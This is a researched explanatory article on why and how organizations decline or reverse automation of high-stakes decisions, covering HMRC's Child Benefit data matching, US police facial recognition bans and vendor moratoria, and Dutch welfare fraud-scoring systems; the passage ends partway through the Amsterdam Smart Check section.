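# When organizations refrain from automating high-stakes decisions

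## What it means to refrain from automating a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people that an official, judge, doctor or soldier would otherwise make. Governments, companies and armed forces use it to check benefit claims, price insurance and guide weapons. Some organizations that could automate a serious decision decline to do so, and others automate it but later go back to having people make it. Abstention means not letting a machine make a given decision, whether by choice or because the law requires it. Police forces, welfare agencies, courts, insurers, airlines, armies and AI companies have all abstained.

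### Degrees of automation

A decision can be partly automated in several ways, as the process for stopping a family's Child Benefit shows. The United Kingdom pays this benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for a first child in 2026-27. Claimants who move abroad generally lose the right to it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax department that runs the benefit, had no reliable way to find people who left without telling it, so in 2024 it began comparing its records with airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes what happened next.

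At the lowest degree of automation, the machine only provides information. The data match gives an HMRC officer the names of claimants who seem to have spent 12 weeks or more outside the country, and the officer looks into each one and decides. At the next degree, the machine recommends which payments to suspend, and the officer agrees or disagrees. At a higher degree, the machine ends a payment on a set date unless an officer steps in. At the highest degree, the match ends the payment without any officer being involved.

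One part of Child Benefit is already highly automated. When a child reaches 16, payments stop automatically unless the family confirms that the young person is staying in education. The claimant can prevent this, but has to know about the rule and act in time.

The travel-data scheme is harder to classify. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making, because a member of staff made every suspension. That description fits the 2024 pilot well. Experienced staff first checked each match against payroll tax records and dropped it if the claimant was evidently still working in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 families, 61% of whom turned out to be ineligible. For the national rollout in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available in time. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, and moved it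 to the end of the process. By October it had suspended payments on 23,794 claims. It later confirmed 38% as ineligible; 59% either proved eligible or passed the delayed payroll check.

The missing check explains only part of the difference. The Home Office had also searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC later made eligibility easier to show by letting people confirm it by telephone. Still, HMRC had raised the degree of automation without buying any software, because its staff had stopped asking the question that most often led them to disagree with the data.

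*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, each of which can be automated to a different level. On that scheme, HMRC and the Home Office automated much of the first two and left the rest to staff. Under the framework, automation also changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, the HMRC officer who once investigated a case now processes a match. Accordingly, under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules cover systems that only assist an officer, even where the officer makes the final decision.

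### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a wrong one does serious harm to one or more people, when it is hard to reverse, and when those affected have little chance to avoid it. A decision to arrest someone meets all three conditions, while a music service's choice of the next song meets none.

Lawmakers have arrived at much the same list. Under *Article 7* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission must weigh several criteria before it adds a new use to the Act's list of high-risk systems, including how intense the harm is, how many people it can reach, whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, and how easily the outcome can be corrected. It must also weigh any imbalance of power between the organization and the person, and the benefits of using the system. The article applies only from December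 2027; the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) eased the Act's implementation after technical standards arrived late. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has graded automated decisions by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual".

Of a decision's features, organizations most easily overrate reversibility, because almost any payment can be restored on paper. HMRC backdated the payments it reinstated, but it had settled only 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December. Some claimants told reporters of lost income and distress in the meantime. In its equality assessment beforehand, HMRC had expected a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people, but many of them received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Under the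 AI Act, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, whatever technical means exist to correct it.

The Child Benefit case is near the lower end of what counts as high-stakes. The loss to one household was modest compared with a wrongful imprisonment. The case still qualifies because it affected many households and claimants had no way to stay out of the data match.

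### Forms of abstention

Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed system, while abandonment is a decision to stop building or using one already begun. These definitions follow *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which studied abandoned AI projects through a public incident database and a survey of practitioners. It found that most of the abandonments in the database came after deployment. Non-development leaves far fewer records because few organizations document systems they never built.

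A moratorium is a halt that is meant to end, either on a set date or when a condition is met. HMRC's halt on new enquiries fits this definition. It stopped opening them in late October 2025 while it repaired the process, and resumed in March 2026 after one of its directorates confirmed that it was ready. A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date. A legislature must act to repeal a ban, whereas a moratorium with an end date expires without any action.

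An organization that shelves a system because it is over budget, or because the model does not work, has postponed automation rather than refrained from it. Chappidi and Singh, however, count a project as abandoned whatever the reason, and sort the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, legal concerns, development difficulties, organizational dynamics and lack of resources. Practitioners in the survey often expected to return to their abandoned projects, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". A useful test is whether the organization would go ahead if the obstacle disappeared.

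The test does not always give a clear answer. Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model, after criticism that it could spread misinformation, but in the public statement that Chappidi and Singh cite, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Outsiders often cannot tell which motive led to the decision. Technical failure can also be a moral reason to refrain, when the errors harm people who did nothing wrong. But an organization that refuses to use a machine only because it makes too many mistakes has in effect declared a moratorium with an unstated condition, which better technology may meet sooner than anyone expected.

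### Where the person stands

Most organizations that hesitate to automate a high-stakes decision use a machine but keep a person involved. A person is "in the loop" when the machine can inform or recommend but cannot act until the person approves, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it.

Military usage has made these terms familiar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the Pentagon's definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor and halt an engagement. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The in-the-loop category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch, so a human in the loop chooses the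 target but does not necessarily control each later step. A human on the loop protects people only if they can notice an error and act on it before the harm occurs, which becomes less likely as the machine gets faster.

Human oversight is nominal when a person formally approves the machine's output but rarely changes it. Critics have accused some health insurers of this. Evidence of whether oversight is nominal includes how often reviewers overrule the machine, how long they spend on each case, and whether they have any information that the machine lacks.

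HMRC's scheme shows how an arrangement can drift toward nominal oversight. In the pilot, the payroll check led staff to reject about one match in eight. In the rollout, the remaining upfront checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad, removed about one in twenty. HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October 2025. The National Audit Office does not accuse HMRC of nominal oversight, and staff did weigh claimants' evidence before ending anyone's entitlement. But when a payment was suspended, the officer had little information that could contradict the data. HMRC later ran a simplified payroll check and reinstated 5,327 payments.

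### Why organizations automate, and who feels the pressure

Organizations usually give respectable reasons for automating decisions. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) aims for decisions that are "more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable". The most obvious motive is saving money. HMRC expected its travel-data scheme to save £366 million over five years, or about £14 for every pound spent. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually ask for £3.

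Automated systems have the advantage of being more consistent than tired or prejudiced officials, but they also repeat their mistakes consistently. Passengers who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic, over the land border, could appear in the travel data to be still abroad, no matter how many officers handled their files.

Speed matters most where no person can respond in time or no signal can reach one. The Congressional Research Service gives operations without working communications as a reason for wanting autonomous weapons. Staff shortages also lead organizations to drop human checks, but less deliberately. At HMRC, work went ahead without the payroll check because the people who could perform it were missing, and nobody seems to have argued that the check was worthless.

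Fear of falling behind is the motive that varies most with an organization's position. A monopoly agency such as HMRC has no rivals, so it can refrain from automating without losing ground. The pressure on it comes from budgets and auditors. For example, the head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts two years in a row because of fraud and error in Child Benefit. HMRC also wouldn't lose customers if it automated badly, because families cannot claim Child Benefit anywhere else.

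By contrast, a firm in a competitive market loses business by refraining from automation if a rival automates and cuts its prices or waiting times, unless a law binds both firms or customers will pay for human judgment. However, competition does not always favour automation. Chappidi and Singh mention the payments company Klarna, which retreated from an "AI-first" policy.

An army that falls behind its rivals may be defeated in war. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and according to the Congressional Research Service, officials have stated that the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. The same officials have not publicly confirmed whether it is already developing them. When armies keep such programmes secret, each side has to guess how much restraint the other is showing, and a cautious side will assume the other is showing little.

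### Questions to put to each case

A working team, a board or a legislature can decide not to automate a decision, but their choices carry very different force. The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived, and the payroll check put that advice into practice. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff removed the check at a workshop in May 2025. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

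When an organization gives up nothing by holding back, its restraint is weak evidence of what it will do when it has more to lose. HMRC gives up mostly time. When it restarted in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before any suspension and opened 50 enquiries a week, then 100 from the second half of April. At 100 a week, the roughly 14,700 matches it had put off from the first rollout would take almost three years, though it plans to speed up.

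It matters who can reverse a decision not to automate, and whether they need permission. The staff who dropped the payroll check did not need anyone's permission. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing based on the pilot, but HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter and did not tell the board about the change. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes of that kind.

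An organization may be slow to notice a breach. HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no direct measure of how claimants fared, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. It understood the problem in mid-October, about ten weeks after the first suspensions, when calls from claimants mounted and the press and members of Parliament took up their cases. It learned only after the rollout had begun that the travel search now covered five years. Even so, this breach was relatively easy to detect, because a family knows at once when its money stops, whereas a person moved down a list by a hidden score may never find out.

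Restraint does not always last. In reintroduction, an abandoned system returns under its old name or a new one. In displacement, another organization, vendor or place carries on the same automation after one has stopped. Restraint can also lapse within a single office, without an announcement. HMRC kept its payroll check during the 2024 pilot, dropped it at the start of the rollout, restored it in simplified form that autumn, and since March 2026 has again carried it out before any suspension.

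## Police facial recognition: city bans and company moratoria

HMRC could decide by itself whether to restore or drop a check. In the United States, thousands of police forces, city councils and legislatures make decisions about police facial recognition, as do the companies that sell to them. Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces. From 2019, about twenty cities and counties banned their police from using it, and in June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on providing it. Some of those cities and counties have since permitted its use, and officers in others have worked around the bans.

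### From a photograph to an arrest

A search starts with a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then scores how similar this template is to that of each image in a database. The database may hold jail booking or driving-licence photos. Clearview AI, one of the most popular suppliers to US police, searches billions of images scraped from social media and other websites.

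The software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity score. There may be dozens of them, as MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post, and a person has to pick one or reject them all. Unless the software requires a minimum score, the list is never empty, because some faces will always be the closest even if the person in the picture is not in the database.

A minimum score removes the weakest candidates, but a search of a large database can still list innocent people. Their expected number is roughly the size of the database multiplied by the chance that photos of two strangers will score above the minimum. If that chance is one in a million, a search of ten million photos will list about ten innocent people. Raising the minimum reduces this number, but the software will then miss the right person more often, especially when the image is blurred.

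Police facial recognition is formally a low degree of automation, because officers decide whom to arrest and police policies generally treat a match as an investigative lead that needs other evidence to support it. Milwaukee NNS, a local news service, describes the investigation of a 2021 home invasion and sexual assault, in which a search of surveillance footage produced about five potential suspects. Investigators focused on one of them because of additional evidence, including an identification by his former spouse.

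A facial recognition match led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in January 2020. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and the Michigan State Police matched a still from the shop's video to Williams's driving-licence photo. They told Detroit police in writing that the match was not grounds for an arrest. A detective then showed a line-up containing the photo to a security contractor, who picked Williams even though she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft in person. Police held him for about 30 hours before the case against him collapsed.

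The line-up added very little independent evidence, because the software had searched for a man who resembled the thief. A witness comparing photos with the video was likely to choose him whether or not he was guilty. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

### How accurate the software is

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested products that classify faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labeled them by skin type and gender, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified darker-skinned women between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time, and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time.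 These figures are not rates of false matches, because the products were classifying gender rather than identifying people.

In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published tests of facial recognition software. When software judged whether two photos showed the same person, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps.

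The technology has improved a great deal, and the leading algorithms in NIST's tests now find the right person more than 99% of the time when the photos are clear and front-facing. But police probe images are often much worse, and forces do not always use the best software or the safest settings. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the search tool for the UK's national police database. At one setting, the tool wrongly returned candidates in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

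British police chiefs had already tried to reduce this disparity by raising the minimum score. They reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting too few leads, The Guardian reported that month. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

### The police case and the wrongful arrests

Police find facial recognition most useful when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. The Milwaukee Courier reported that the city's police department credited it with helping to identify suspects in shootings and sexual assaults, and that the mayor supported it because catching criminals reduces crime. It can also help find missing people. In 2018 police in Delhi reported that a four-day trial had matched 2,930 missing children with photos of children in care.

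These successes are hard to evaluate without knowing how many of the cases detectives would have solved anyway, or how many searches produced no useful leads. Few police forces could answer either question. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin asked Milwaukee police for their records, waited five months and threatened to sue. The department then replied that it did not track requests for face searches in individual investigations. Its log of searches goes back only to 2024.

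The count of wrongful arrests is incomplete too. MacMillan found at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, who had sued after police arrested them with the help of facial recognition. Loyola University Chicago's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement* reports a dozen or more cases in which false matches led to dismissed charges. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida.

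Those numbers are small compared with the number of searches, but they are a minimum. Investigators rarely mention a search in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants, who cannot challenge a search they don't know about. When the ACLU of Wisconsin examined 16 cases that Milwaukee police had chosen as examples, some of the police reports did not mention facial recognition.

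Police answer that a match is only a lead, and that wrongful arrests happen when officers skip the rest of the investigation. The Williams case partly supports this, since the detective had a clear written warning, but it is also a reason to doubt that warnings are enough.

Many opponents would object to police facial recognition even if the software never made a mistake. At a public hearing in Milwaukee in February 2026, Nadiyah Johnson, the founder of a local technology organization, argued that "guardrails do not fix the core problem", because once a surveillance system exists, it targets a growing range of people. More accurate software makes that worse. The reason lawmakers pass a ban affects how long it lasts, because a fall in errors gives them a reason to reconsider only if they acted because of errors rather than surveillance.

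### The city bans

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. Its police had tried the technology between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the ban passed, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, so the city gave up little. The ban did not apply to businesses or residents. Somerville, in Massachusetts, and Oakland followed within months, and in 2020 Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

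Many more bans followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. Austin's council passed its ban the next month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. Minneapolis passed one in 2021. One campaigner there told Vice that a ban "would have been a harder argument to make" to the average middle-aged white resident before the protests. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police from using facial recognition, according to the Security Industry Association, a trade group. These bans did not cover most of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

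In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to use surveillance tools. According to SFist's *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024), the measure also allows them to fly drones with facial recognition.

### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised

The three companies made their announcements within four days of each other, during the protests over Floyd's murder. They promised different things, though press coverage often treated the announcements as a single withdrawal.

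| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Customers affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | All | No end date |
| Amazon | To suspend police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for facial recognition | Police, but not groups looking for trafficking victims or missing children | One year |
| Microsoft | Not to sell facial recognition to police departments | US police departments | Until the country has a national law "grounded in human rights" |

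IBM's promise was the broadest, but it covered only "general-purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 the company won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including a face-matching system. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge because the platform had a specific purpose and was not for mass surveillance, but campaigners saw the contract as a return to the facial recognition market.

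In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", so it can end it at any time. The moratorium covers only the comparison of faces, not Rekognition's other functions. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video, and Amazon said that this did not breach the moratorium.

Microsoft tied its 2020 promise to the passage of a federal law on facial recognition. The promise did not mention federal agencies. As of September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive law of this kind, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). In 2024 Microsoft also changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to forbid US police departments to use it for facial recognition.

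None of the three gave up much revenue. Microsoft had no police departments as customers for the technology when it made its promise, and Amazon had only a few. Clearview AI and other specialists, for whom police are a core market, kept selling. The promises therefore did little to limit what police could buy, though they showed legislators that large companies would accept regulation. Some technology companies have also refused military work, where they had more money at stake.

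### Borrowed searches

Police who are barred from running face searches can ask another force to run them. After their city's ban, Austin police received the results of at least 13 face searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. MacMillan found emails in which Austin officers asked for at least six of these searches, and one detective mentioned that colleagues in the robbery unit had recommended the Leander officer. Austin's council had foreseen this and also prohibited the use of information obtained through facial recognition. The department said it had never authorized the searches.

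San Francisco police asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches, none of which found a match. The department disclosed the searches in an addendum to its 2022 annual surveillance report, which the city requires. A spokesman conceded that the requests violated the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

Other agencies sometimes identify suspects for city police without being asked. The head of an intelligence centre that serves police across Northern California told MacMillan that his analysts always pass on a suspect's name when they find one. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said that city police circulated pictures of suspects to nearby forces, which could search for them unprompted. The police department called his claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

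Some city bans have loopholes that let police use facial recognition. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) described Massachusetts cities where officers could use results from other agencies. In 2020, Pittsburgh council member Ricky Burgess warned that the city's proposed ban was "simply for window dressing" because city police could use the state's system. Pittsburgh police say they do not use facial recognition.

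The bans probably reduced searches, since 13 known searches is few for a city the size of Austin. But public records requests and a mandatory report revealed the known cases, and a city without either might never learn of a breach of its ban.

### Reversals in Virginia and New Orleans

From July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorized it. The ban lasted a year, until the legislature authorized the technology in 2022 for a list of purposes, including identifying suspects and missing people. Police may use only software that scored at least 98% for accuracy in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Legislators set this standard in response to worries about errors, and leading products could already meet it. Police may not offer a match as probable cause for a warrant or track people through public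 places in real time.

New Orleans banned facial recognition and predictive policing software in December 2020. Violent crime rose, and in July 2022 the city council voted 4-2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. The new ordinance still forbade using the technology as a "surveillance tool".

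Police then used facial recognition for surveillance anyway, through a private organization. Project NOLA, run by former officer Bryan Lagarde, has about 5,000 cameras, some of which recognize faces. When one of them detected someone on a watch list, an app sent officers the person's name and location. This is more automated than searching for a face after a crime, because the software picks the person out of a crowd and officers must decide within minutes whether to make a stop. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests over two years before The Washington Post exposed the practice in May 2025.

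The Marshall Project (2025) reported that supporters of live facial recognition pointed to falling crime in New Orleans. Crime was also falling in most other large US cities, including those without the technology.

Police chief Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in spring 2025. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, ACLU, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects that November. Lagarde told one detective that he had reactivated her account. The department dismissed a complaint about such requests, saying they were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley thinks it reasonable to presume that the practice continued into 2026, but the emails end in November 2025.

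Project NOLA has no contract with the police for the council to cancel, and public records laws do not apply to it as they would to a city department. The council considered a law endorsing the arrangement but declined to pass it. Informal restraint has been more effective in Chicago and Detroit, which both bought similar live systems but, according to Stanley, never switched them on after realizing how much opposition they would face.

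### Milwaukee's moratorium

Milwaukee police never had their own facial recognition system. In April 2025 the department acknowledged that for two or three years it had obtained searches through other agencies' licences, without a written policy. Its chief of staff, Heather Hough, later said the practice began before 2021, according to KFIZ's *Police in Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*. The department was also considering an offer from the company Biometrica to provide access to its software in exchange for 2.5 million booking photos.

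More than 60 residents came to a meeting of Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission on 5 February 2026, where commissioners learned that the police department had continued its facial recognition searches while drafting a policy. The next day the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, banned facial recognition throughout the department. Hough said the department still considered the technology useful but that "public trust is far more valuable", the Wisconsin Examiner reported in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). The police union said the decision risked shifting danger onto residents and officers.

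The decision, which officials called both a ban and a moratorium, is a moratorium because it lasts only until the department has developed a policy with the commission. It was not entirely voluntary. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that state legislators had stripped the commission of much of its power over police policy, but that the commission and the city council were still ready to step in if the chief did not act. By acting first, Norman kept control of the terms. The county sheriff's office soon announced that it would not use the technology either, FOX6 reported.

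The halt did not help people who were already in court because of earlier searches. In September 2026, Milwaukee County was still prosecuting cases in which investigators had used facial recognition, and nobody outside the police knew how many. Prosecutors say they hand over whatever they receive about a search, though some leads from early in an investigation do not reach them at first. The state's public defenders learn to look for vague phrases such as "investigative lead" in police reports. Even when they confirm a search, they may not be able to find out how the company trained its software.

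### National rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

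A country that wants these exceptions must pass a law allowing them. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must apply for it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if they are refused. The Act treats searches of recorded images as high-risk rather than prohibiting them, so most of the searches that led to the American wrongful arrests would not fall under the prohibition.

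Britain, outside the European Union, is expanding live facial recognition without a dedicated law. Police park a van with cameras in a busy street and compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, in part because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to deploy the cameras. The force revised its policies and resumed using it. In January 2026 the government announced that the number of vans would rise from 10 to 50, enough to make them available to every force in England and Wales.

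The strongest figures in favor of the technology come from London's Metropolitan Police. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, which led to 962 arrests. The force counted ten alerts as false. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, although the force considers the number too small to show bias. If these figures are right, errors are now a weak argument against well-run live recognition, and the remaining objection is that police scan three million faces to arrest fewer than a thousand people.

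Democrats in the US Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait, and withhold certain grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar moratoria. Courts could not admit evidence that agencies obtained in violation of it, and people could sue over unlawful use of their data. Only another act of Congress could lift the moratorium, which makes it a ban.

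Federal lawmakers reintroduced a moratorium on biometric surveillance in 2021 after an earlier version failed to advance, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. They tried again in 2023, as Pramila Jayapal's office announced in *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*. In February 2026, some of the same lawmakers proposed a narrower ban for the two main immigration agencies, which already use facial recognition on a mobile app. All of the 2026 bill's sponsors named by IANS are Democrats or caucus with them, and Republicans control Congress.

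### Ending a program or changing its vendor

Two Californian cities recently faced the same choice over licence-plate readers that use Flock Safety's technology to record passing cars and let police search for them. San Diego, one of them, voted 7-0 in council on 16 November 2026 to end its agreement with Flock and the company that provided the cameras, worth about $2 million a year. The police chief said the system would be off within about a day, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026). Councillors were responding to mistrust of how police used the cameras and to fear of the federal immigration crackdown.

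San Diego's council has now voted to switch off 500 streetlight cameras, which the city installed after an earlier set was switched off. The city had agreed to spend $30 million on the earlier cameras about a decade ago, and public opposition ended that program too, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

Fresno's council also voted unanimously to drop Flock, on 3 December, but it bought 88 plate readers from another company, Axon, in a wider deal worth about $26.6 million. Residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year and raised the same concerns about Axon. Mike Karbassi, a council member, told them that he could not take away a tool that police had long used to solve violent crimes: "I don't want that on me" (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). He put the burden of proof on those who wanted police to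 stop using the readers. The council must still approve rules for the new cameras before police can turn them on.

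## Welfare fraud scoring and automated debts in the Netherlands and Australia

Welfare agencies, like police, use software to choose whom to investigate, and some have also let it decide how much people owe. They have a duty to look for errors because they spend public money, and the law defines who is entitled to it. Between 2019 and 2023, the Netherlands and Australia gave up three well-known systems for finding errors. A court stopped SyRI, a Dutch national system, and Amsterdam ended its own, Smart Check, after a pilot. Australia ended Robodebt, which had billed people for money they did not owe, only after years of legal warnings.

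### How SyRI selected people

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) linked records from different parts of the Dutch government to find people who might be committing fraud involving benefits, taxes or employment. It had a specific legal basis from 2014, but Dutch agencies had linked records for this purpose before then. In a project that began in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities, since a home that uses almost no water may be empty.

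A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run one. The project could use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, taxes, debts, education and pensions. The Hague District Court ended SyRI with its judgment *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), in which the judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would fall outside these categories.

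A processing agency linked the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran a risk model on the linked data. The model gave points for each warning sign, and more points for rarer ones. If the total passed a preset cut-off, the agency decoded the person's identity and sent the data to analysts at the labor inspectorate. The analysts removed cases they thought were false alarms, and the minister sent "risk reports" on the rest to the bodies that had asked for the project.

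The government gave a few examples of warning signs, such as a person receiving welfare as a single householder but a healthcare allowance meant for married couples. Such a mismatch is a fair reason to ask questions, and a risk report did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. But the minister could keep the report for two years, police and prosecutors could request it, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

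SyRI became notorious despite its limited use. The Dutch government launched only five SyRI projects after 2014 and confirmed in court that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts.

### Why the court stopped it

Several civil rights groups sued the Dutch state in 2018, joined by the country's largest trade union federation. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with that right only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges therefore must decide whether the law strikes a fair balance between its public purpose and the loss of privacy.

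The court largely agreed with the government about SyRI's public purpose. The state estimated welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion and social security fraud at another €153 million, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. The judges held that fraud weakens public support for the welfare system and that the government should use new technology to fight it. The court did not require the government to prove in advance that the system worked, although the claimants argued that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing.

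The government lost because of its secrecy. It refused to disclose the risk model or the warning signs, arguing that people could change their behavior to avoid triggering them. It told the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges could not check this or tell whether the model treated poor people or immigrants as suspicious. The inspectorate's human check did not reassure them, because how analysts made the final selection was also secret. No independent body reviewed projects beforehand, and each agency decided for itself whether its data were needed.

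The worry about evasion is reasonable for some warning signs. But the government had offered no substitute for disclosure, such as an outside auditor who could see the model, so it had little evidence to defend SyRI's fairness.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. It left in place a neighboring provision that lets the same agencies exchange data to fight fraud, and it did not decide whether SyRI broke the European rule on solely automated decisions. The court objected to the legislation "in its current form" but did not ban risk scoring, so a more open system might have been allowed.

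### The childcare benefits scandal and Rotterdam's model

A much larger scandal was under way when the court ruled. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had been building risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, using an algorithm meant only to help spot fraud. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over them in 2021. The scandal made Dutch politicians wary of any system that used algorithms to cast suspicion on welfare claimants.

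Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, used a model for years to score welfare recipients for possible fraud before suspending it. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reported that the model's inputs included age, sex, marital status and aspects of behavior. Journalists found that it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city had agreed to share the outline of the algorithm with them and accidentally sent its training data as well.

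Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organization, that it had never run code designed to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency said the same of its own model. Without such tests, neither had an unfavorable result to hide, and Rotterdam had no internal evidence that could have led it to stop using the model sooner.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

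Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. In the existing process, caseworkers reviewed every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors among a larger share of those it investigated. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

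The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model marked applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

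Staff made the later decisions. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a marked application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

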